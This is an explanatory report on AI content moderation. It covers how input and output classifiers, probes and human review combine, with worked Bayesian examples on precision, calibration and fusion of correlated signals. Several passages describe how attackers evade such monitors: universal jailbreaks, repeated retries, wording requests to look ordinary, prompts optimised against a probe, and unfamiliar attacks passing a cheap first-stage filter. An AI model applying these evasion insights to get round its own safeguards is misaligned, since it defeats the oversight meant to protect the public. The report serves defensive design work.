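# Combining evidence of user intent with output classifiers in AI moderation

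## The two kinds of evidence and the errors a moderation system makes

AI moderation is the screening of what people ask an AI model to do and what the model writes in reply, to keep the service from helping with malware, weapons and other serious harm. Classifiers do most of this screening. They are models, usually smaller than the one they monitor, that score how likely a text is to be harmful. Developers can use two kinds of evidence, the model's answer and *request evidence*. Request evidence is anything known before the answer exists that bears on the user's purpose, such as the wording of the request, the earlier turns of the conversation, the history of the account or a verified identity.

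Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. For example, instructions for testing a company's network for weaknesses cover which addresses to scan, how to spot out-of-date software and how to try a known flaw on it. A consultant hired by the company and an intruder need exactly the same text. Such help is called *dual use*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, classes penetration testing (a simulated break-in with the owner's consent) as "high-risk dual use", and distinguishes legitimate from harmful cases by who does the work and under what authorisation. Smaller requests can be dual use too. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which may be routine defence or the first step of a breach.

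A system that looks only at content must either refuse both the consultant and the intruder or help both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes this argument and also warns that most of what a system can infer about purpose comes from text the user typed, and anyone can type "I am a certified tester". Identity checks and professional certificates are harder to fake. The system's answer is also evidence, because an intruder who wants working steps must at some point get them written down, even if in disguise. Its weakness is that the steps don't show what the reader will do with them.

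### One exchange, layer by layer

If a user asks a large service for such steps against a particular range of addresses, the request will meet several checks. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. Developers place safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

An *input classifier* scores the request alone, before there is a response. It uses the wording and any other context the developer passes along. On Anthropic's Fable models, the checks also cover memory, web search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. An input classifier can't take the answer into account, and the same question may lead to general advice on firewalls or to a working exploit.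 It can also miss many harmful requests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested a classifier that decided which prompts should get an extra protective instruction. The classifier cleared as safe 116 of 300 harmful requests from the public test set HarmBench. The paper then drops the classifier, gives every request the instruction and adds a check on the response.

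If the request passes, the model may still decline it, because its developer has trained it to. The model can draw on the whole conversation, and it can also give a partial answer, explaining how defenders approach the problem but leaving out the exploit. But safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block, can bring that ability out again.

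More checks run while the model writes. An *output classifier* scores the generated answer alone, while an *exchange classifier* scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Published work does not always separate the two. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) defines "response classification" as a judgment on the request and the response together, which this report calls exchange classification. Checking the answer alone helps by removing the attacker's framing, but it also removes any sign that the user was a consultant. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, the model does this by re-reading its own text in a fresh context that contains only the text and an instruction to review it. Some developers also use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being guarded. A probe takes little compute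 and can flag a harmful passage before it is complete.

Later review uses logs, so it can consider many exchanges together. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who sends a large number of queries within an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques, none of which triggers a filter on its own. Reviewers also have time to use slower models and human judgment. But by then the user has already received the answers, and an attacker can break up the pattern by spreading the queries over several accounts.

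Finally, a service can act on the account: it can end the session, close the account or restrict its responses to later requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more conservative refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. These measures can limit what the same person gets in future but do nothing about the steps already delivered.

### Counting the errors

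Any refusal policy will block some benign exchanges and allow some harmful ones, as Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* argues for cybersecurity, so the useful question is how many of each. As an illustration, suppose a service has 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that an output classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.1% of the benign ones.

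| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The basic measures differ mainly in what they divide by. *Recall* is the share of harmful exchanges that the system flags, in this example 90 out of 100. The *evasion rate* is the share of harmful exchanges that it misses, 10 out of 100. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign exchanges that it flags, 0.1%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, 90 out of about 1,090, or 8%. About eleven in twelve flags therefore fall on people who did nothing wrong, even though the classifier flags only one benign exchange in a thousand.

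Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

With the numbers above, precision is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0009999), or 0.083. The second term in the denominator is much larger than the first because benign exchanges far outnumber harmful ones, so better recall barely improves precision. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only to 9%, whereas a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%.

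Computer security had this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson thought nobody would then respond to them.

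Precision therefore depends on the data as well as the classifier, and a figure measured on a test set can be badly wrong for live traffic. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with a detector from a different field. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two pools of data where most items were genuine positives, but it was 18.3% on a third pool where 10.5% of items were. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% from the third pool's base rate. Test sets for moderation commonly contain a large share of harmful prompts, while misuse of an AI service may be far rarer than 10.5%.

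### Refusal rates and evasion rates

The *refusal rate* is the share of all traffic that the system blocks, rightly or wrongly. It is easy to report, because a company can count its blocks without finding out which were right, but it is also easy to misread. If the service above blocks every flagged exchange, its refusal rate is 0.109%, close to its false-positive rate of 0.1%. They are similar only because harmful exchanges are so rare. If more attackers arrived and 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the refusal rate would rise to about 1%, while the false-positive rate would stay at 0.1%.

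The model's own refusals also inflate the number of blocks credited to a guard classifier when both are reported as a single total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately in a system with a guard in front of a model. In batches of 100 encoded harmful requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44.

Operators cannot count the harmful exchanges that nobody noticed, so they estimate evasion rates from tests in which someone plays the attacker, and each rate holds only for the attacks tried. After Amazon researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Evasion is therefore below 1% for that technique, but the result does not estimate the rate for new ones. On OpenAI's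 own cyber jailbreak tests, which cover a wider set of attacks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for comparing the two models on the same attacks, but the remaining 8.5% does not predict how often determined attackers will succeed, because they look for prompts outside the test set.

An average miss rate also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Ten misses in 100 may be unrelated, or they may all come from one *universal* jailbreak, which works on most questions in a domain and gets anyone who has it through nearly every time. Attackers can retry, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a service loses much of its protection if it keeps no record of the requests it blocks.

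### What a score means

So far the classifier has either flagged an exchange or not, but most classifiers can return a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off for flagging. *Calibration* is agreement between the score and the observed frequency of harm, so that 70% of the exchanges scored 0.7 are harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is zero for perfect calibration. It is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

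Good calibration and good detection do not always go together. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest guard classifiers in its comparison, gave less reliable confidence estimates than the paper's own model. An average calibration error can also hide large differences between harmful and benign items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tested language models as moderators, Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much, and its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error of the models ranked but missed the most harmful items.

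A guard whose scores bunch at the extremes is hard to run at a low false-positive rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that only outputs a label with one that reasons before its verdict. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a single rescaling cut to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to move a threshold. When held to a false-positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Even that rate would mean about 10,000 false flags per million harmless exchanges.

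Calibration, like precision, depends on the base rate. If half of a test set is harmful, 99.9% of the flags from the classifier in the worked example are right, so a confidence of 0.999 in a flag is well calibrated. In live traffic, only 8% of the same classifier's flags are right. Berlin (2026) observes in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that attacks change quickly while benign traffic stays fairly stable, and therefore ties each score to a false-positive rate instead of a probability of harm. A given cut-off then flags about the same share of benign traffic after the team retrains the model. To convert a score into a probability of harm, an operator still needs the base rate and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears in harmful exchanges than in benign ones.

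### What a system can do with a flag

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists the common responses: block or change the answer, end the session, send the exchange to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, report it to law enforcement. Wybitul proposes matching the response to the classifier's confidence. When confidence is high, the system would refuse immediately and show the user which verification would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, it would add logging and a further safety review. Anthropic also passes many blocked requests to a less capable model. The right cut-off depends on the response, because a wrong flag has different consequences for each one.

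Blocking all 1,090 flagged exchanges stops 90 harmful ones and turns away about 1,000 legitimate users, or roughly eleven for each harmful exchange stopped. That may be acceptable when the harm is help with a serious attack. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer dangerous ones.

With a weaker model, the consultant gets a poorer answer instead of none. The intruder gets that answer too, so the method's safety depends on the weaker model's abilities and its own safeguards.

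Human review takes staff time and reduces users' privacy. Reviewers would read about twelve exchanges to find one harmful one, so strangers would see the conversations of eleven other users. Review is also slow, which matters little in an investigation but a great deal when a user is waiting for a reply. *Frontier Mitigations* still considers human review useful for ambiguous, high-stakes cases and for checking the automatic systems. Ignoring the flags is not a solution either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that in older security systems, acting on every alarm is expensive, but acting on none makes the detector useless.

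Closing an account requires the most evidence, because a customer can rephrase a refused question far more easily than recover a lost account. If every flag in the example came from a different account and the service closed them all, it would shut out about 1,000 innocent customers to remove 90 misusers.

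## A worked example of combining a request score with an answer score

In the example of one million exchanges, about eleven of every twelve flags fell on people who had done nothing wrong. A flagged answer is more worrying when the request also looked suspicious, so the request can help separate the right flags from the wrong ones. *Fusion* means turning several scores into one decision. The same example shows how much fusion can gain and which assumptions that gain depends on.

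### Bayes' rule in odds

Combining evidence is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of harm are the number of harmful exchanges divided by the number of benign ones. Before any score arrives they are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Now take some piece of evidence *E*, such as a flag on the answer, and keep only the exchanges that have it. A share P(*E* | harmful) of the harmful exchanges remains, and a share P(*E* | benign) of the benign ones, so the new odds are:

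odds after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | harmful) / P(*E* | benign)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The output classifier flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of benign ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900 and raises the odds of harm from 1/9,999 to 0.09. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 8.3%, the precision from the earlier table. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 10% over 99.9%, so it cuts the odds to about a tenth.

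Suppose the service also has an input classifier, which flags the request as suspicious in 80% of harmful exchanges and 2% of benign ones. A flagged request then has a likelihood ratio of 40, and an unflagged request has a ratio of 20% over 98%, or about 0.20. By itself, a flag raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to only 0.4%.

If the two classifiers err independently, their ratios multiply. Independence means that among benign exchanges, a suspicious request makes a flag on the answer neither more nor less likely, and that the same holds among harmful ones. A suspicious request and a flagged answer then have a joint ratio of 40 × 900, or 36,000. The odds of harm become 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. If the request is ordinary and the answer is flagged, the probability of harm is about 2%.

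| Request | Answer | Harmful | Benign | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Flagged | 72 | 20 | 78% |
| Ordinary | Flagged | 18 | 980 | 1.8% |
| Suspicious | Not flagged | 8 | 19,978 | 0.04% |
| Ordinary | Not flagged | 2 | 978,922 | 0.0002% |

The request score splits the flags into a small group that is mostly correct and a large group that is almost entirely false positives. Human reviewers who read only the first group would find 72 harmful conversations among 92. With the output classifier alone, they would have to read about 1,090 conversations to find 90 harmful ones.

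### When a suspicious request also sets off the output classifier

Real classifiers are unlikely to be this independent. A biologist who studies pathogens asks about dangerous organisms as part of the job, so the requests look suspicious. The correct answers contain many words that an output classifier may have learned to associate with weapons, so both classifiers can flag the same harmless person for the same reason.

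Suppose that benign users with suspicious requests trigger the output classifier 2% of the time instead of 0.1%. About 400 benign exchanges now have both signals, instead of the 20 expected under independence. The harmful exchanges with both signals still number 72, so the probability of harm falls from 78% to about 15%. Bayes' rule still gives the correct probability if the second ratio is changed from 900 to the ratio for an output flag *after a suspicious request*, which is 90% over 2%, or 45.

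The classifier's overall figures can hide the problem completely. Its false-positive rate is still 0.1% if 400 of its 1,000 false positives come from suspicious requests and 600 from ordinary ones. To detect the dependence, a team has to measure the rate separately on benign exchanges with suspicious requests, which requires a test set of real or realistic questions from biologists, security consultants and similar users.

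*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model for responses, lists "prompt-driven firing" among the guard's recurring errors, meaning that the request causes the guard to flag a harmless response. To reduce errors on borderline material, the developers first relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard began to treat the whole topic as safe. They then paired every safe response with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. The two differ only in whether they give real help with the harm, so the topic doesn't indicate which one is safe.

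### Blocking on either signal or on both

The simplest ways to fuse two yes-or-no signals are to block when either one fires or to block only when both do. Under independence, the example gives these results:

| Rule | Harmful exchanges blocked, of 100 | Benign exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 72 | about 20 |
| Suspicious request alone | 80 | about 20,000 |
| Flagged answer alone | 90 | about 1,000 |
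| Either signal | 98 | about 21,000 |

Blocking when either classifier flags an exchange lets a harmful one through only if both miss it, which happens in 2% of cases (20% × 10%). But it also blocks every harmless exchange that the input classifier wrongly flags. Requiring both classifiers to flag an exchange removes nearly all the false positives, but an attacker then needs to fool only one of them.

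Dependence between the two signals affects the two rules differently. With the biologists from the previous example, requiring both signals blocks 400 benign exchanges instead of 20, while blocking on either signal blocks slightly fewer than before, about 20,600, because more of the false positives overlap. However, the either-signal rule loses recall when both signals miss the same harmful exchanges. In the worst case, all ten harmful exchanges that the output classifier misses also have ordinary-looking requests, and recall drops from 98% to 90%.

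The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that blocking the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios first gives the highest possible recall for a given false-positive rate. This works because the likelihood ratio for each kind of exchange is the recall gained by blocking it, divided by the increase in the false-positive rate. In the example, a suspicious request with a flagged answer comes first, with a ratio of 36,000, followed by an ordinary request with a flagged answer at 184 and a suspicious request with an unflagged answer at 4.

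Going down this list produces three rules in order: block when both signals are present, block whenever the answer is flagged, and block when either signal is present. The list never produces a rule that blocks on the request alone. Such a rule blocks about 20,000 suspicious requests with unflagged answers and lets through flagged answers to ordinary requests, so it has lower recall than the output classifier and twenty times as many false positives.

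How far down the list to go depends on how bad each kind of error is. Viswanathan and Varshney's *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (1997) reviews how networks of sensors reach a joint decision. The Neyman–Pearson approach it describes needs only a limit on false alarms, while the Bayesian approach needs the base rate and a loss for each kind of error. An operator who can estimate these losses should block when the odds that an exchange is harmful are greater than the loss from a wrong block divided by the loss from a miss. With the numbers above, requiring both signals is best if missing a harmful exchange is less than about 54 times as bad as blocking a benign one. Between 54 and about 2,500 times, blocking on the flagged answer alone is best. Above that, the service should block on either signal. A company could therefore reasonably use different rules for questions about phishing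 and questions about pathogens.

If the operator fixes the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the best rule in this list uses the flagged answer alone, and the request adds nothing. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved a similar result for sensors. Two detectors that have the same error rates and report only yes or no cannot outperform one of them at its own false-alarm rate, and at least three are needed to do so.

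Much of the loss comes from reducing each score to a yes or a no. In one example, each of four sensors detects 95% of signals and gives false alarms 5% of the time. Raising the alarm when at least two sensors report a signal detects 99.95% of signals, with 1.4% false alarms. Adding up the raw measurements instead detects 99.98%, with 0.1% false alarms.

### Letting the request set the cut-off

Keeping the output score changes the result for the two classifiers as well. Suppose that the scores of benign answers follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and those of harmful answers one with a mean of 4.37, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of benign answers and 90% of harmful ones, exactly as before. The likelihood ratio of a particular score *x* is the height of the harmful curve at *x* divided by the height of the benign curve:

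likelihood ratio of *x* = exp(4.37*x* − 9.55)

A score right at the cut-off has a ratio of only about 52. The figure of 900 covered all scores above the cut-off, including some that are much stronger evidence. The request can change the decision only when the score is near the cut-off.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the service should flag an exchange when the ratio of the request times the ratio of the score exceeds some constant *k*. Taking logarithms, a suspicious request contributes 3.69 and an ordinary one −1.59, so the conditions are:

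after a suspicious request: 3.69 + 4.37*x* − 9.55 > ln *k*

after an ordinary request: −1.59 + 4.37*x* − 9.55 > ln *k*

The two cut-offs on *x* therefore always differ by (3.69 + 1.59) / 4.37, or 1.21. Together they form a *conditional threshold*, a cut-off on the output score that depends on the request evidence. The operator still has to choose *k*, which moves both cut-offs up or down together. For an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, the cut-offs are about 2.03 and 3.24.

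| | Cut-off | Benign exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious request | 2.03 | 2.1% (about 420) | 99% (79 of 80) |
| Ordinary request | 3.24 | 0.06% (about 580) | 87% (17 of 20) |
| All | | 0.1% (about 1,000) | 97% |

Recall rises from 90% to about 97% without any extra false positives. With cut-offs of about 2.68 and 3.89, the operator could instead keep recall at 90% and reduce false positives from 1,000 to about 120. This would raise precision from 8% to 43%, whereas catching seven more harmful exchanges raises it only to 9%.

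The choice of cut-offs also changes who gets false positives. With a single cut-off, 0.1% of benign exchanges with suspicious requests are flagged. With the first pair of cut-offs, 2.1% are flagged, about twenty times as many, while the false positive rate for everyone else falls by about 40%. Service can therefore become much worse for security consultants and biologists even when the overall false positive rate is unchanged.

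Sensor network researchers arrived at the same design decades ago. Viswanathan and Varshney describe a chain in which the first detector passes its decision to the second, which uses that decision to choose between two thresholds. For two detectors, the best such chain does at least as well as the best arrangement in which both report to a central point, because the second detector can always make its own decision and then apply the central point's rule to both decisions. This guarantee doesn't extend to longer chains, and with very many detectors, reporting in parallel is better. A chain of two suits AI moderation because the request arrives before the answer.

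Dependence between the two scores reduces this gain too. Suppose the output classifier tends to give higher scores to harmless answers on suspicious topics, so that 2% of them pass the original cut-off of 3.09. An operator who assumed independence and lowered the cut-off to 2.03 would flag about 16% of benign exchanges with suspicious requests, or 3,200 instead of the expected 420. With the right cut-offs, about 2.80 and 3.36, the overall false-positive rate returns to 0.1%. But recall is then 92%, so the request score adds two percentage points instead of seven.

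### Attackers who make the request look ordinary

Conditional cut-offs make it easier for an attacker whose request looks ordinary to avoid detection. The first pair catches 87% of such exchanges and the pair that spares benign users catches 68%, compared with 90% for a single cut-off. The calculation assumed that 80% of harmful requests look suspicious, but this share will fall as attackers learn which wording the input classifier flags and change their requests. Once it drops below about a quarter, the first pair catches fewer attacks overall than the single cut-off, at the same false-positive rate on benign traffic.

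Attackers can change this kind of evidence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe on a model's activations while it read a prompt. On ordinary test prompts, the probe gave a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one 93% of the time. It blocked none of the prompts that an attack program had optimised with knowledge of the probe, because the attack had moved their scores into the range that the probe gives to benign prompts.

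One defence is to let the request lower the cut-off but never raise it. In the example, the service would use 2.03 after a suspicious request and keep 3.09 after an ordinary one. Attackers who looked ordinary would be no better off than under the single cut-off, and recall would be about 97% as long as attackers did not adapt. There would be about 400 more false positives per million exchanges, because ordinary requests would no longer raise the cut-off.

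Evidence that is hard for attackers to produce is a better reason to raise the cut-off. If anyone can type that they are a certified tester, the likelihood ratio of that claim will drift towards 1 as attackers copy it. A verified identity keeps more of its value as evidence because, as Wybitul argued, it is harder to fake. Harm is still possible, since criminals can steal accounts and verified people can misuse a service.

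### Adding up logits

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios when there are more than two signals. Each exchange in the example starts at −9.21, the natural logarithm of its odds of 1 to 9,999. A suspicious request adds 3.69, and an ordinary one subtracts 1.59. A flag on the answer adds 6.80, and the lack of one subtracts 2.30. A suspicious request with a flagged answer ends at 1.28, the logarithm of the odds found earlier, 3.6 to 1. The same sum can include evidence from many requests by one account, provided the requests are independent pieces of evidence.

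Chair and Varshney derived this rule for sensor networks in 1986. A detector with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* contributes ln(*r*/*f*) when it fires and ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)) when it does not. The system compares the total with a threshold. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) states that the rule is optimal for fixed yes-or-no decisions if the detectors err independently and the operator knows their error rates. The rule cannot recover information lost when the detectors turn scores into decisions. Simple voting, such as blocking when at least two of three classifiers fire, is a special case that fits detectors with equal error rates. It would waste information here, because a flag on the answer counts for almost twice as much as one on the request.

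Most classifiers can provide a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that they assign to harm. If both classifiers are calibrated on live traffic, each logit already includes the base rate, so the correct way to combine them is to add the two logits and subtract the base rate's logit once. Here, a suspicious request has a logit of −5.52, a flagged answer has one of −2.41, and the base rate has one of −9.21. The combined logit is therefore 1.28, which corresponds to a probability of 78%. Without the subtraction, the total would be −7.93 and the probability 0.04%.

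The constant does not matter if the operator sets the cut-off by how much traffic it blocks, because only the order of the scores then determines which exchanges are blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, averages the logits of a probe and a small classifier, which puts exchanges in the same order as adding the logits would.

A plain sum gives both logits a weight of 1, which is right only if the signals are independent. Suppose the input classifier also returns a score with normal curves, with means of 0 for benign and 2.90 for harmful requests. A cut-off of 2.05 on this score reproduces the earlier rates of 80% and 2%. If the correlation between the two scores is *ρ* in both groups, the best weights are:

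weight on the request's logit = (1 − *ρ* × 4.37/2.90) / (1 − *ρ*²)

weight on the answer's logit = (1 − *ρ* × 2.90/4.37) / (1 − *ρ*²)

The table applies them at an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the answer score alone has a recall of 90%.

| Correlation | Best weight, request | Best weight, answer | Recall with best weights | Recall with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
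| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.66 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 85% |

With independent signals, recall is slightly higher than the 97% from conditional thresholds, because the system now also uses how suspicious the request is. At a correlation of 0.66, the request score adds nothing to the answer score, although it is still useful on its own. Giving the two scores equal weight there makes the system worse than the output classifier alone. Above 0.66, the best weight for the request score is negative, because a suspicious topic partly explains a high answer score and so makes it weaker evidence of harm.

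An operator will rarely know the correlation but can estimate the weights from labelled exchanges, usually with logistic regression. This finds the weights and the constant that best predict the labels from the two logits. Because it fits both weights together, it accounts for the correlation in its data. It does not automatically capture the case of the biologists, where the same flag means something different after a suspicious request. To capture that, the operator can add the product of the two signals as an extra input or fit separate cut-offs for the two kinds of request. A larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together can in principle learn this and subtler patterns.

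Abdelkader and colleagues caution that when a rule is learned from data, a good fit in training does not establish its false-alarm rate under new conditions. The problem is acute in moderation because harmful examples are scarce. Only 100 of the million exchanges are harmful, so a team will probably have to take most of its harmful examples from its own tests. The relationship between request and answer in those tests may differ from the one in real attacks.

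Exact formulas exist for dependent signals, but they quickly require too much data as detectors are added. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule with correlation coefficients for every pair of detectors, every triple and so on. When all the coefficients are zero, the formula reduces to the original rule. With two detectors, it needs one coefficient for benign cases and one for harmful cases, but with five it needs 26 for each. Viswanathan and Varshney note that if the designer must also choose how each detector makes its own decision, finding the best solution under dependence is in general intractable.

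### Calibrating scores before fusion

Poor calibration can be harmless for a single classifier with a cut-off set on benign traffic, because a classifier that exaggerates all its logits by the same factor still ranks exchanges in the same order. Combining scores makes calibration matter more, because an overconfident classifier gets too much weight and can far outweigh the other. Suppose the output classifier doubles its logits, so that a flag adds 13.60 instead of 6.80. An ordinary request with a flagged answer then gets a total of 2.80, or a probability of 94%, when the true figure is 1.8%.

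This kind of overconfidence is common. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated. Their preferred remedy was *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 would correct the classifier that doubles its logits.

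The developer chooses the temperature using a fresh set of labelled examples. For each candidate temperature, the developer calculates the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label at that temperature, then picks the candidate with the lowest average. Confident mistakes greatly increase this average, called the cross-entropy, so a classifier that makes many of them ends up with a higher temperature and less extreme scores.

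Temperature scaling cannot change which label the classifier scores as more likely. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property. They also point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, which can happen simply because the set is too small, the fit keeps lowering the temperature and makes the classifier more confident without limit. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the adjustment can only reduce confidence. A moderation team with a few dozen obvious attacks in its calibration set would be wise to use it.

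Changing the temperature also cannot correct for a different base rate, because a logit of zero stays at zero. Platt scaling, a related method, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can shift all the scores up or down. If a team calibrated its classifier on a set that was half harmful and wants probabilities for live traffic with 1 harmful exchange in 10,000, it should subtract 9.21 from each logit. This correction assumes that the harmful exchanges in the set resemble those in live traffic, and that the benign ones do too.

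*Isotonic regression* makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the error. It fits the non-decreasing series of steps that best matches the observed frequency of harm. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, this resembles sorting scores into bins and using the frequency in each bin, except that the data determine where the bins begin and end. For example, four equally large groups of exchanges might have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with 10%, 30%, 20% and 70% of them harmful. The third group has a higher score than the second but a lower rate of harm, so the method merges the two and gives both a probability of 25%.

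Such steps can fit a curve that no single temperature would fit, but they need more data, particularly at the top of the scale. They also erase differences between scores on the same step, which fusion may need. If every exchange on the highest step happened to be harmful, the method assigns a probability of 1, which has an infinite logit, so no evidence from the request could outweigh it. A developer has to cap such values before adding them.

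All these methods assume that future exchanges resemble the calibration set, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested this with a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes only uncertain prompts to a model that needs more. The first-stage classifiers scored prompts by word frequencies, and one of them used isotonic regression for calibration. Of the attacks from sources absent from the training data, 72% received confidently benign scores and never reached the second model, because the first stage gave almost no weight to words that were not in its training data. Lowering the threshold for referral would help only with prompts that received less confident scores.

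### Why correlated stages add little

A service can also add a second check on the answer itself. If each check misses 10% of harmful exchanges, it is natural to expect that both together will miss 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact share that gets past two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, when both see the same input:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. If each check misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × *ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 5.5%, so the second check removes fewer than half of the first check's misses, compared with nine tenths if the misses were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 1 it removes none. The formula applies to a system that blocks if either check fires, so the second check also adds its own false positives.

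The comparison is fairer at a fixed false-positive rate. Suppose two output classifiers each have the normal scores from above, and the system adds their scores and allows 0.1% false positives overall. If the classifiers are independent, recall rises from 90% to 99.9%. At a correlation of 0.5, recall is 97%, and at 0.9 it is 92%. A second, nearly identical classifier therefore adds about two points of recall but doubles the compute. A weaker input classifier can add more if it makes different mistakes.

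Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlaps among checks that review AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. By Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula, this means a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

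A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it would add. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself, yet caught two or three that each group had missed. No attacker was adapting to the checks in this test. Anyone who knows a fixed set of rules can write an action that matches none of them, so the near-independence might not hold in a real attack.

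Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, calculate the same effect on precision for tools that judge whether a test attack on an AI system has succeeded. When 5% of attempts succeed, a scorer with a likelihood ratio of 3 is right in 14% of its positive verdicts. Sending those verdicts to an independent judge with a ratio of 8.5 raises the figure to 57%. But if the judge repeats the scorer's mistakes, its ratio falls towards 1 and precision falls back towards 14%. They conclude that the second stage should come from a different provider, look at a different kind of evidence or apply a rule that the first model cannot satisfy by mistake, so a second prompt to the same model does not qualify.

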